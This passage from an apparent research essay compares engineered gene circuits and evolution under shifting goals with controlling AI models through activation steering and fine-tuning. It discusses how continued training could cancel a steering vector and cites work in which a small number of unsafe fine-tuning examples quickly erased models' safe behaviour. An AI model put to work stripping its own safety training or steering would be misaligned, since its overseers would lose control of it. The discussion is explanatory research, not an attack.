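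Burden slows growth, but imposed genes can also change how quickly bacteria adapt. Experiments on the lag when bacteria switch foods show that the effect depends on the genes. Schink and colleagues cite work in which *E. coli* forced to overproduce enzymes for glycolysis took much longer to switch to acetate. *Suboptimal resource allocation in changing environments constrains response and growth in bacteria* reports that ordinary *E. coli* paused for about 3.5 hours between glucose and acetate, while bacteria forced to make some of the enzymes for acetate in advance paused for less time. Both interventions made the cell produce protein in a quantity it otherwise would not have, but the extra glycolysis enzymes committed it further to its current food, whereas the acetate enzymes prepared it for the next one.

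The prepared bacteria are the best biological evidence against the idea that outside control always reduces adaptability, although whoever prepared them had to know which food was coming.

Steering resembles a gene circuit in that both compete for something limited. In models that rescale their activations, a larger steering vector leaves a smaller share for the original activation. A vector that is perpendicular to the original activation and equally long shrinks the original part to 71% of its former length after rescaling, and one three times as long shrinks it to 32%. In both steering and gene circuits, a gentler intervention can also last longer or work better than a forceful one, as the loss of abilities at high steering strengths suggests for steering.

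Engineered gene circuits fail because of evolution. Cells mutate as they reproduce, and faster-growing mutants replace the cells with a working circuit. A steered model doesn't reproduce and its weights don't mutate, so no faster-growing copy replaces it. The steering vector stays for as long as the developer keeps adding it. The short life of gene circuits therefore gives no reason to expect steering to wear off.

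The biological results do give a reason to expect steering to weaken if training continues while it is on. Suppose a developer adds a fixed vector m·v to one layer and goes on training the model on ordinary text. The vector makes the model's predictions worse, and training can cancel it completely by changing that layer's bias from b to b − m·v. Training would then remove the vector's effect much as mutation and selection disable a circuit, but probably faster, because it follows the slope of the loss instead of relying on chance mutations. Researchers could test this by measuring how much of the steering effect remains after every thousand training steps. The engineers' second design suggests including training examples on which the model does well only if it keeps the steered behaviour.

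Fine-tuned behaviour can also be lost, even when no steering is applied. When Ji and colleagues trained models on safe answers and then on a smaller number of unsafe ones, the safe behaviour disappeared quickly. But the unsafe answers directly trained the models to do the opposite, whereas a broken circuit spreads only because the intact one burdens its host cell.

### Evolution under changing goals

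Control can use changing goals instead of a single fixed target. In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) simulated the evolution of logic circuits and RNA molecules under goals that changed from time to time. Each new goal combined the same subgoals in a different way. The evolved circuits and molecules then adapted quickly to new combinations of these subgoals.

In a made-up example, a circuit has four inputs. Subgoal P is to detect whether the first two differ, and subgoal Q whether the last two differ. The goal alternates between "P and Q" and "P or Q". A circuit that computes P and Q in separate parts can adapt to each change by replacing its final gate, so selection favours that arrangement. If the goal becomes "P but not Q", this circuit again needs changes only at the end. A circuit that evolved under "P and Q" alone might give the right answers without having a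 separate part for either subgoal, and would then have to evolve almost from scratch to meet the new goal.

In these simulations, the person who sets the goals is the controller, selection is the means of control, and the new goal is the disturbance. The controller exerted plenty of control throughout, and this made the organisms more adaptable because the control varied systematically. Separate parts for P and Q would be of little use if the new goal shared no subgoals with the old ones.

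This comparison with training is the closest of the six. *How evolution learns to generalise* (2017) explicitly compares a lineage's ability to evolve with a learning system's ability to generalise. Evolution and learning both adjust an inner structure to improve a score on past conditions, and the resulting structure may suit only those conditions or also suit related new ones.

Experiments on neural networks partly support this. Fine-tuning on images corrupted in many ways gave one of Hwang and colleagues' image classifiers its largest gain in robustness. Rotating through eight languages at first helped Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' larger models learn Vietnamese.

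After enough cycles, though, the same models became worse at it. A network can evidently learn useful parts from varied goals while something else, still unidentified, reduces its ability to learn. The simulations by Parter and colleagues show the benefit of variety, but a developer who changes a model's tasks to keep it adaptable would also have to watch for this loss.
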